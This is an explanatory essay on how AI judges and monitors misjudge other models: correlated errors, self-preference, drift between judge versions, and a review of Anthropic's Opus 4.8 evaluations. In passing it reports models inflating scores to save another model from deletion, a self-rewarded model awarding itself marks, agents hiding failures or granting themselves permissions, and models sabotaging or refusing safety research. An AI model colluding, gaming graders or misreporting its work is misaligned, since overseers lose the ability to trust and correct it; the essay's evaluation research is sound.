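A judge can also overrate work because it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of exam questions, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

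Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger set of models and 2.2 in the smaller. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the most extreme case, Google's Text Unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

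Kim and colleagues then marked each model's answers using the answers of a second model, the judge, as the key. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because a shared wrong answer counted as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Some judges overrated models from their own company by much more than they overrated other models.

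Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine AI judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The team gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions twice, once with answer options and once without. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference solution. The multiple-choice answers provided a measure of similarity.

Like kappa, this measure counts only agreement beyond chance. It calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy, so two good models don't score as similar merely because both are usually right. It also treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

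All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. It was generally lower for larger judges.

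The similarity measure uses only the models' choices among options, so writing style plays no direct part in it. The result fits Roytburg and colleagues' argument that a judge often accepts a wrong answer because it can't solve the question. It also means that a judge from another company can still be very similar to the agent. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend has continued, finding a judge that is both capable and different from the agent has become harder since 2025.

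### Shared character

Developers now train models to have a particular character, meaning their values and typical manner. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family. Judges were no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family.

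A judge's character may therefore work more like severity than favouritism, changing the scores of related and unrelated models alike. But judging stories is a matter of taste, and judging whether an agent reports its work honestly might be different. If a developer trains both the payment agent and the judge to sound reassuring, the judge may treat "The full test suite passes" as a harmless simplification.

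Garg was also concerned about a conflict between a monitor's insight into an agent and its independence from that agent. Earlier research found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data does. The best monitor for an agent might therefore be a model built on the same base, but that model could also share the agent's blind spots.

*EigenBench* (2025) scores models against a written set of values and gives more weight to judges whose own behaviour fits those values, on the assumption that they are better at recognising such behaviour in others. Because a model's weight depends on the scores it receives, similar models that misread the values in the same way could increase one another's influence. Comparing the judges' scores with human verdicts on a sample of the work would show whether the assumption holds.

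*AI, 동료 살리려 거짓말·점수 조작…버클리 실험서 드러나* (Choi, 2026) reports that some models in a Berkeley experiment also gave high scores to wrong answers when a low score meant another model would be deleted.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

An agent can learn a judge's preferences without seeing text that the judge wrote. In many training methods, a model scores the agent's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores are consistently wrong in some way, the agent learns that error too.

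Suppose an agent writes ten equally good reports and training reinforces the one with the highest score. The judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the judge makes the same error each time it reads the same report. On average, it will overrate the winning report by about 0.77 points, and it will do so again if it also scores the final evaluation. On average, a second judge whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.6 with the first judge's will overrate the report by about 0.46 points, and a judge whose errors are unrelated to the first judge's will score it correctly.

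Li and colleagues measured this effect in a model trained first on human-written material and then on a teacher's choices between pairs of answers. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to produce the preferred answer in a pair. The preference leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for training on the teacher's own answers. A choice between two answers probably conveys less of the teacher's style than a full answer does. Showing the model four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without any training, produced no bias towards the teacher's student (−2.7%).

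The 5.2% may understate the risk for agents. Longer training gives an agent more chances to find what a judge overrates, particularly if the agent keeps producing new attempts for the judge to score.

In an extreme case, the agent and the judge are the same model throughout training. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had the small model Qwen3.5-2B rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the rating as the reward. When rating, the model wasn't directly rewarded for giving high numbers, since any valid number was acceptable. The 60 runs ended very differently, and in some the model learned to include marks for itself in its answers, such as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls it a toy project, and most of the prompts were questions about the model itself, but it shows how an unsupported claim of success can raise a score.

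It is harder to tell whether this happens in leading models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. His impression is based on using the model and on other people's reports, and it doesn't identify the cause.

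An agent trained with a judge's scores can learn to exploit that judge's errors. A developer can reduce this risk by using a different judge for the final evaluation. A newer model from the same family is a weaker precaution, because it may repeat many of those errors.

### How much several related judges are worth

The engineer may feel safer if five judges approve the payment agent's repair than if only one does. How much the extra approvals should reassure the engineer depends on whether the judges make their mistakes on the same work.

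Suppose each of *n* judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent judges would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Averaging the scores of five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 is about as accurate as averaging 1.5 independent judges, from 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6). If each judge is typically off by 1 point, the average of the five is typically off by 0.82 points, compared with 0.45 for five independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because any number of them is equivalent to at most about 1.7 independent judges (1 / 0.6).

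The formula assumes that all the judges have equally large errors, every pair has the same correlation, and the developer takes a simple average. It also leaves out any harshness or leniency the judges share. If all five judges score everything one point too high, their average is one point too high even when ρ is zero.

Shared errors have an even larger effect when an engineer accepts only repairs that every judge passes. If each judge wrongly passes 30% of bad repairs, five independent judges would all pass a bad repair about 0.2% of the time. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, that figure rises to about 14% under a standard model of correlated votes (the beta-binomial).

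### Judges from different developers

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each pair of sentences was the majority of 100 human votes. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16.

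The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3 32B. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer needs reference labels to know which judge is best, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice when there are no labels.

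Coming from the same company explained little of the overlap between judges. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, while pairs from different families averaged 0.39. Two judges from one family are equivalent to 1.39 independent judges by the formula, and two from different families to 1.44. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, slightly fewer than the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

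Many of these items were ambiguous, and the models may have agreed on a reasonable reading that most people rejected. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On a test that asked them to pick the better of two answers, they were equivalent to 1.99, and belonging to the same family mattered about twice as much as before. Having the judges reason before answering increased the correlation between their errors.

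*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. The paper predicted that errors would be more strongly correlated within model families, but this was not generally the case. One dataset did show the expected difference, with correlations 0.19 higher within families. Two Qwen judges trained identically except for the random seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. This suggests that closely related models share more errors, although unrelated models also share many.

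The choice of company may still matter when the panel includes models from the agent's own company. In Kohli's main tests, the judges assessed pairs of sentences, so there was no related agent to favour. Five GPT judges might share a preference for a GPT agent's style on top of their ordinary errors, and judges from other companies would dilute that preference. Pombal and colleagues' mixed panel reduced GPT-5's advantage on code but didn't remove it.

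Some errors come from the way the developer sets up the task, and changing the models won't remove them. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on a single rule with verdicts on a rulebook containing it. In one case, an AI answer encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for several weeks without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked this as a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but not when given the whole rulebook. Every judge in the study became less consistent as the number of rules grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. Models from five different companies would probably share this leniency if given the same long rubric. Clearer rules and extra training of the judge improved consistency, while prompts that asked for structured reasoning didn't reliably do so.

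The judges in AICET's test were lenient too. They generally recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones.

A sensible way to score the payment agent would be to use one judge from another developer, check one criterion per call, and have a program run the €9.00 refund. The outside judge guards against a preference for the agent's style, and the program doesn't depend on any model's arithmetic. Before paying for a larger panel, the agent's developer could measure how the judges' errors correlate on human-labelled work. Kohli's estimate became stable at about 200 items, but the developer's sample would need enough failed runs to show whether the judges miss the same ones.

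## Why scores of successive versions may not show a trend

Suppose the payment agent's developer publishes an average score of 6.0 out of 10 for one version of the agent and 7.6 for the next, but replaces the judge between the two releases. The new judge might have given the old version more than 6.0, so the agent may have improved by less than 1.6 points.

### Four reasons a score can change

A change in a published score can come from four sources:

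change in score = effect of the agent's work + effect of the judge's severity + effect of the judge's leniency towards this agent + effect of the tasks or test set-up

Replacing the judge model or rewriting its instructions can change how severely it scores, which raises or lowers the scores of all agents even if their work is no better or worse. In the essay audit *LLM Judges as Raters*, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations, and the direction depended on the judge.

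A judge is lenient towards an agent when it scores that agent's work higher than equally good work by other agents. Its leniency can change from one version of the agent to the next, even if the judge stays the same. A new version may make subtler mistakes or write in a style closer to the judge's. If the developer trained it on the judge's scores, it may also have learned what the judge overrates.

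Scores can change because the tasks or the test set-up changed, including the time limit, the tools and the number of attempts. If the developer drops ten tasks that no version could solve, the average rises without any improvement in the agent. This effect is the easiest to remove, because the developer can run both versions on the same tasks under the same conditions. If the tasks have to change, the old version should attempt the new ones too.

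The four effects can also cancel each other out. A stricter judge can hide a real improvement, so an agent may be getting better even when its scores stay flat.

### Scores near the maximum

An agent that averages 9.6 out of 10 can gain at most 0.4 points in its next version, however much better that version is. A judge's errors can lower the highest achievable score further. In the earlier example of 100 criteria, the judge passed 82 of the 85 criteria that the agent had met. At that rate, a perfect agent would score about 96%, so an agent that already scores 96% could improve with almost no change in its score.

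In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest score observed so far. They compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the uncertainty in that gap, and found saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and benchmarks put together by experts were less likely to be. Keeping the test questions private made little difference.

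The figure of 29 depends on a debatable way of calculating uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. At a score of 90%, this gives a standard error of 3 percentage points instead of 0.3, which makes saturation look more common. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed at the same saturation level, out of five levels, although their order from least to most saturated changed little.

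Adding harder tasks gives agents room to improve again, but it also changes the test, so the average score may fall even if the new agent is better. The developer can make the two scores comparable by running the old agent on the harder tasks too.

### When the judge changes

The essay audit included five pairs of older and newer judges that scored the same 977 Portuguese essays.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
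|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five differences were larger than chance would explain. They had no common direction, even within one family. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next. Sunkavalli used the judges through a hosted service, so some of the differences may come from the software that runs the models rather than the models themselves.

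If a school scored one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, it would see a decline of 133 points even if both groups of students wrote equally well. Sunkavalli removed this false decline by adjusting each judge's scores against 100 essays with human scores, which brought the average change to −0.1 points. A single adjustment is typically off by 6.6 points, so a real change of 10 points could still go unnoticed.

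An average can also hide larger changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score machine-learning research proposals from a fixed pool of 348. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. The change was mainly in severity, which a developer can largely correct by adjusting the average.

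Gemma 4's average score was close to Gemma 3's, but Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. An agent that progressed from weak to strong work would therefore seem to improve much more under Gemma 4 than under Gemma 3. Adding a constant to every score would not correct this.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its comments were specific to each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed ones than in the sound ones, but its scores didn't reflect those differences. A series of agent scores from such a judge would be nearly flat whatever the agents did. The fault depended on the wording of the prompt and on the material. Rewording the prompt partly restored the differences in scores, and the same model didn't have the problem when it scored code reviews.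 A developer can therefore learn little about a judge from its reputation on other tasks.

Greater knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to be the main reason the newer versions scored differently. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same background facts about each proposal, the gap between the old and new versions' scores barely changed.

### Fixed reference sets

A fixed reference set is a set of records that a developer keeps unchanged and scores again whenever the judge changes. Because the records are the same each time, any change in their scores can't be due to the agent.

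Such a set can be small. In the essay audit, scoring the same 20 essays with the old and the new judge detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points between the two versions of Opus, took about 100 essays to detect. This check doesn't need human scores, because it only compares the two judges.

A developer who has human scores could instead track the judge's agreement with people. That agreement changed in four of the five updates, but it was a weaker warning sign. With 20 essays, it revealed the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and it wouldn't have shown whether the new judge was stricter or more lenient.

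Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before a developer adopts a new judge. If more than half of the scores are the same, or the judge barely separates good work from bad, the developer shouldn't use it. If switching to the new judge changes the ranking of the work more than rescoring with the same judge does, the developer should rescore the old work or keep the old judge. If only the average score has changed, adjusting the scores is enough.

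They settled on the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the test needs more independent trials. In one trial, it correctly detected that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but the shift was 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 reference proposals and 0.73 on the larger pool. The reference set included deliberately chosen sound and flawed proposals. For agents, a random sample of ordinary runs would give a better estimate of how much the published average will move.

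A provider may also change a judge without telling the developer. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitors for this by mixing a few human-labelled items into the new work that the judge scores. If the product's scores fall while the judge's scores on the labelled items stay the same, the product has probably become worse. If the judge's scores on those items also move away from the human labels, the judge has changed.

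Li tested the method on chat answers and summaries. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs on chat answers. With a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each test is another chance for one. The labelled items must appear often enough to reveal a change in the judge before the product's scores trigger an alarm.

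A developer should score the reference set with a new judge while the old one is still available. During the essay audit, Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 because the provider had reclassified it as a legacy model. Sunkavalli noticed when the service refused all 12 of the fixed essays that the audit periodically sent to every judge. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the developer can keep a copy.

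### Why keeping the same judge isn't enough

A developer could avoid changes in severity by keeping the same judge, and could use a reference set to confirm that the judge hasn't changed. But the reference set contains only old work, so it can't show whether the judge makes the same errors on a new agent's work.

Consider again the judge that recognises 82 of 85 met criteria and catches 7 of 15 failures. It gives the old agent a pass rate of 90%, and the true rate is 85%. It then gives the new agent 93%. The correction that Lee and colleagues use gives very different results depending on how many of the new agent's failures the judge catches:

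| Share of the new agent's failures that the judge catches | New agent's true pass rate | Change from the old agent |
|---|---|---|
| 7/15 (47%), as before | 92% | +7 points |
| 30% | 87% | +2 points |
| 20% | 79% | −6 points |

If the judge misses 4 of every 15 failures (about 27%), the true rate is still 85%, and the entire rise comes from three more misses per 15 failures. The judge hasn't changed in any of these cases, and its scores on a reference set would be identical.

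A small human sample can't distinguish these cases. To tell 7/15 from 4/15 with 80% power, the developer would need almost 90 failures from each agent. If 15% of the criteria are failures, that means labelling about 600 randomly chosen criteria per agent.

Similar changes in error rates occur with real coding agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) used three fixed judges to assess the code that 35 public versions of mini-SWE-agent wrote for 250 software issues. The reference labels came from running each project's tests. Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions with each judge. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, the judge's scores indicated an upgrade that the test results couldn't establish.

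The judges also accepted more failed code from the more capable agents, even after Li accounted for differences between tasks. This exaggerates progress. The same pattern appeared among eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, although that check used the same 250 issues.

One likely reason is that stronger agents make subtler mistakes. Another is that the tests sometimes reject correct code. As agents improve, they produce fewer real failures, so correct code makes up a larger share of the code that fails the tests. A judge that accepts this correct code is right, but Li's method counts the judge's decision as an error. Human review of the code could distinguish between the two explanations, but it is still pending.

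Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version can increase the error, as Fiedler also found with Gemma and Qwen. In Li's study, this correction raised the error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, though some of the increase is due to chance.

Errors in absolute scores matter less when they are equal for both agents. On law questions, Fiedler's Mistral judge overrated both Gemma and Qwen by about 39 points but still scored Gemma 2.5 points higher, close to the true gap of 2.6.

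A change in the judge's sensitivity can also hide progress. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's true success rate rises from 63% to 65%. The judge correctly passes 90% of the old version's successes but only 87% of the new version's, and correctly fails 95% of both versions' failures. The observed pass rate therefore falls from 58.55% to 58.30%, so a gain of 2 percentage points looks like a loss of 0.25. Schultzberg recommends collecting human labels for both versions, which can reveal the difference in the judge's errors.

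Judges are more reliable when agents differ a lot. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, the success rates that the most accurate judge gave 24 phone agents had a correlation of 0.97 with the human results. This is good evidence that the judge can separate strong agents from weak ones. It is weaker evidence that the judge can rank two successive versions correctly, because a judge can put 24 agents in nearly the right order and still reverse two that are only 2 points apart.

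### Scoring both agents with both judges

To find out why the score rose from 6.0 to 7.6, the payment agent's developer can use a crossed design, in which both judges score the stored records of both versions.

| | Old agent | New agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| New judge | 6.8 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

The new judge gives the old agent 0.8 points more than the old judge did for the same work, so that part of the published rise comes from the difference in the judges' severity. The other 0.8 is the new judge's estimate of the agent's improvement. The old judge's estimate is only 0.5, so the judges disagree about the remaining 0.3.

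The disputed 0.3 may come from the new judge's bias towards the new agent, for instance because they belong to the same model family. It may also reflect real improvements that the old judge missed. If the new version handles the €9.00 refund correctly, an old judge that can't do the arithmetic would give no credit for that. Newer judges can be much better at telling good work from bad. In Zhang and Yang's tests, the average scores of sound and flawed proposals were 1.0 standard deviation apart with Gemma 3 and 3.9 apart with Gemma 4.

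The new judge may also use more of the scale, and so would put larger gaps between other agents too. The developer can check this by having both judges score a few unrelated agents. The disputed 0.3 could also be due to chance. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the 0.3 is 0.2. Because both judges score the same records, some of these errors should cancel, and the developer can calculate the uncertainty from the differences on each record.

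If the difference of 0.3 is too large to be chance and the new judge doesn't stretch the scale, the four averages can't show whether kinship or better discernment caused it, because both would produce the same numbers. A third judge's scores might show a gain of 0.6, but that judge could share the new judge's preference or the old judge's inability to check the repair. The developer needs reference labels from tests or from experts who don't know which version produced each record.

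If experts score the same records and find a gain of 0.8, the new judge was right and the old one missed part of the improvement. If they find a gain of 0.5, the extra 0.3 is undeserved, and the developer shouldn't count it as progress, whatever the cause. It might come from subtler mistakes in the agent's work rather than the agent's kinship with the judge. Finding out would require a comparison with equally bad work by an unrelated agent. Experts may also space their scores differently from the judges, so yes-or-no criteria give a cleaner comparison than a ten-point scale.

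If the old judge is no longer available, the developer can't get the 6.5. The new judge can still score the old records, which gives a line from 6.8 to 7.6. This line is better than the published one because it removes the change in severity, but it includes the disputed 0.3, and a reader couldn't tell from the line that there was a dispute.

The problem grows if the developer replaces the judge at every release and adds up the gains measured with each new judge. If each measured gain is 0.3 points too high, the total will be 1.5 points too high after five releases.

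### What a series must report

A series of scores needs at least the following before readers can treat it as a trend:

- the exact version of the agent, judge and rubric behind each score, and any known relation between the judge and the agent
- results for successive versions on the same tasks under the same conditions
- both judges' scores for the same records from the old and new agents, whenever the judge changes
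- reference labels for a random sample of each version's work, with the number of failures and the judge's error rates for each version
- a confidence interval for each change, and the share of runs with the maximum score

The labels are the most expensive item, and a developer who has them may not gain much from the judge. Jiapeng Li found that with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's scores narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%. Labelling about nine more tasks would have had the same effect. For a close comparison, the developer might do better to publish the labelled results as the main series and use the judge to look for problems in the remaining runs.

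A developer who can't afford labels should at least break the line on the chart wherever the judge changes and call the vertical axis "judge's score" rather than "performance".

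## Published scores that developers' models gave to their newer models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it published scores that the previous version, Claude Opus 4.7, had given the new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes the method in enough detail to work out which biases would cancel out in the comparison. In September, Anthropic published another series of scores, in which its models rated how much of the company's research Claude leads.

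### Fifteen scores from one judge

Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its models in Claude's constitution. To measure how closely the models follow it, Anthropic chose 40 areas where the constitution describes something more specific than ordinary good behaviour. An investigator, a model that tests another model, built simulated scenarios around each area. It played the user, invented tool results instead of using real tools, and could rewind a conversation to try something else. This produced roughly 1,000 records for each of four models, from about 25 conversations per area. The models were Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a more capable model that wasn't generally available.

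Opus 4.7 scored every record on 15 dimensions. One covers the overall spirit of the constitution, four cover broad areas such as ethics and safety, and ten cover specific traits such as honesty. A score of −3 means a clear violation and +3 means complete alignment. Opus 4.8 was the best model, or statistically level with the best, on all 15 dimensions, and was the strongest on eight.

"Best or level on all 15" is easier to achieve than it sounds. The noisier the scores are, the more models count as level with the best. The dimensions also overlap, since a dishonest answer would lower the scores for honesty, ethics and overall spirit at once. Because the same judge reads the same records for every dimension, the 15 results are much weaker evidence than 15 separate tests would be.

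Another weakness of the scale is that a 0 can mean either that the dimension didn't come up or that the response was competent but unremarkable. If honesty came up in 400 of one model's 1,000 records and 600 of another's, and both models earned +2 each time, their averages would be 0.8 and 1.2 even though they were equally honest. This could happen because the conversations began from the same instructions but soon diverged. So large a difference in how often honesty came up is unlikely with 25 conversations in each of the same 40 areas, but some of the gaps between models' scores may be small enough for a smaller difference to explain.

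### Which kinds of favour cancel

Anthropic warns that the scores may reflect Opus 4.7's biases, and that a model may score well because it reasons like its judge. The company doesn't think this explains much of Opus 4.8's result.

All four models belong to the Claude family, so if Opus 4.7 favours every Claude model equally, the differences between them are still correct. Favour that grows with similarity to the judge doesn't cancel. In this invented example, three models deserve the same score:

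| Model | Deserved score | With equal favour | With favour that grows with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Its successor | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A less similar model in the family | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

In the last column, the successor seems 0.2 points better than the less similar model. But it seems 0.1 points worse than the judge, because the judge's own work is the most similar to what the judge would produce. This kind of favour could therefore have helped Opus 4.8 against Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but it would have put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage against Opus 4.7.

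A newer model trained on verdicts from similar judges could still have an advantage over its judge, because it can learn behaviour that the judge rewards but doesn't show itself. Anthropic writes that its tests share no tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with its training. However, the constitution is central to that training, and Anthropic describes the text it gave the judge as concrete enough to serve as a direct training signal. If Claude models misread a passage of the constitution in the same way, Opus 4.8 may have learned the misreading, and Opus 4.7 would then reward it.

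Anthropic could check this by having another developer's model judge the same stored records, as in the crossed design. If both judges' scores showed the same gaps between the four models, similarity to Opus 4.7 would be a poor explanation for those gaps.

### What the self-preference test measures

Anthropic discounts the bias because of a separate experiment on records of agents at work. The records came from a small model in Anthropic's Haiku class that was not one of the judges. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic told the judge in some cases that Claude had produced the record and in others that another company's model had, then compared the average scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

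The experiment had four versions, which varied whether the judge was told that it was Claude and whether it reasoned before scoring. In one version, Opus 4.7 scored records 0.4 points higher when they were attributed to Claude. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable difference in any version.

Because only the label changes, a difference in quality can't explain the result, as it could in most other measures of self-preference. But the test can't detect other ways a judge might favour its own family, such as responding to a familiar style without any label, as the teachers in *Preference Leakage* did. One small model produced all the records in Anthropic's test, so their style was the same under both labels.

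The test also can't detect reasoning that the judge shares with the agent. A judge that would add the unnecessary cent to the €9.00 refund will accept it under either label, so the experiment will show no self-preference. If Opus 4.8 makes that mistake more often than Sonnet 4.6 does, Opus 4.8's score will still be too high.

The experiment's finding of no bias in Opus 4.8 also doesn't apply to the constitution scores, because Opus 4.7 judged those and did show a bias. That bias may not have mattered much, though. The judge's instructions included passages from Claude's constitution, and some of the conversations were about Claude's own nature, so it could probably tell that all four models were Claude. Any bonus for the name would then have gone to all four and cancelled out. The experiment therefore mainly measures bias that would not have affected the comparison between them. Measuring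 the remaining bias would require comparing equally bad work by Opus 4.8 and an unrelated model, as Pombal and colleagues did for GPT-5.

### The behavioural audit

Anthropic also ran a broader audit of about 2,600 sessions per model, based on about 1,300 scenario descriptions. The scenarios included attempts at misuse, routine work and opportunities for the model to misbehave. In some sessions, the tested model worked on an isolated computer with real tools, so part of the evidence comes from genuine agent records.

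The judges scored the sessions on several dozen dimensions, on a scale that goes up to 10. One dimension is failure to disclose bad or lazy behaviour, which includes leaving out important facts about what the model did earlier with its tools. The payment agent would do badly on this dimension. Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 on most measures and roughly matched Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without its usual refusals acted as investigators and also scored the sessions. Switching investigators never turned a significant result in a model's favor into a significant result against it. This makes it less likely that the results depend on how harshly one judge scores. But both judges are Claude models, so their agreement may reflect traits that Claude models share.

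Anthropic doesn't say explicitly whether it reran the older models for this audit. It reports the same number of sessions and the same pair of investigators for every model, which suggests that it did. For Opus 4.8, it also added 23 scenarios based on real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine the company. Even if the older models weren't tested on these, 23 of about 1,300 scenarios could change an average score by at most 0.18 points out of 10.

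The choice of scenarios may matter more. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which a model had already acted recklessly. A model would be at a disadvantage if those sessions were its own, and Anthropic says bias is most likely in the measure of reckless tool use.

The problem is clearer in a separate set of 500 prompts, which ask for a tool the model doesn't have. Anthropic selected them because Opus 4.6 had responded by inventing results. Suppose an old and a new model each invent results for 20% of ordinary prompts, but not for the same ones. On prompts collected from the old model's failures, the new model will still fail about 20% of the time and the old one far more often, so the new model will look much more honest even though the two are equally honest. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6 looks worse on this set than it should, but someone who sees only the chart could read the difference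 as progress.

### Tests with known faults

A judge's model family matters less when the researchers know in advance what the judge should find. In a test of honest reporting, Anthropic gave each model a record of coding work that had partly failed, such as work with failing tests or a missing feature, and asked for a summary. The score depended on whether the summary mentioned the failure. Opus 4.8 left it out 3.7% of the time and Mythos Preview 27.6%. Anthropic calls this a five-fold drop, but the second rate is more than seven times the first.

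This test is better evidence of honesty than a general score from −3 to +3, because checking a summary for one known fault depends little on the judge's taste. Its weaknesses are that the tested model hadn't done the work it was summarising, and that the records were shorter than many of those in which the problem occurs in practice.

In another test, Mythos Preview looked for unknown faults by reading 780 records of dangerous-capability tests for signs that Opus 4.8 had refused or deliberately done badly. Five records scored high enough to trigger a human review, and a researcher found no clear case of deliberate underperformance. Reviewing those five could reveal false alarms but not problems that Mythos Preview had missed. Reading some of the other 775 would help, but finding no problems in 100 of them would only show, with 95% confidence, that Mythos Preview had missed problems in at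 most about 3%.

Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of its alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. The model found the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that Anthropic had not tested specifically for models that game their training. Anthropic agreed that it should measure this better. It had told the model not to look at earlier reviews, because without that instruction the model had found its review of the previous system card and written nearly the same one again. Mythos Preview can notice a missing test but would have difficulty recognizing an assumption that all Claude models share.

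### What the outside tests add

The best evidence against family bias comes from a test with judges from three companies. Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran an audit with the open-source tool Petri. The audit resembles Anthropic's own but uses 346 scenarios and simulates all the users and tools. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every record on six measures, including sycophancy and deception of the user. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 had the best average among publicly available models on nearly all of the measures.

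Averaging reduces the Claude judge's influence to a third, so if that judge alone rated Opus 4.8's behaviour 0.6 points too favourably, the average would be off by 0.2 points. Separate results for each judge would show whether this happened, but the published chart gives only the average. The three judges may also share some errors, as models from different companies often do. The audit used different scenarios and measures, so it can't confirm the 15 constitution scores.

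UK AISI also ran its own tests on an early version of Opus 4.8 to check whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research agent inside an AI company.

| UK AISI result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly refused to help with safety research | 14.1% | 13.7% | 33.3% |
| Continued a sabotage attempt that the testers had begun | 1% | 0% | 7% |
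| Told real work from synthetic copies of it | 79% | 68% | 79% |

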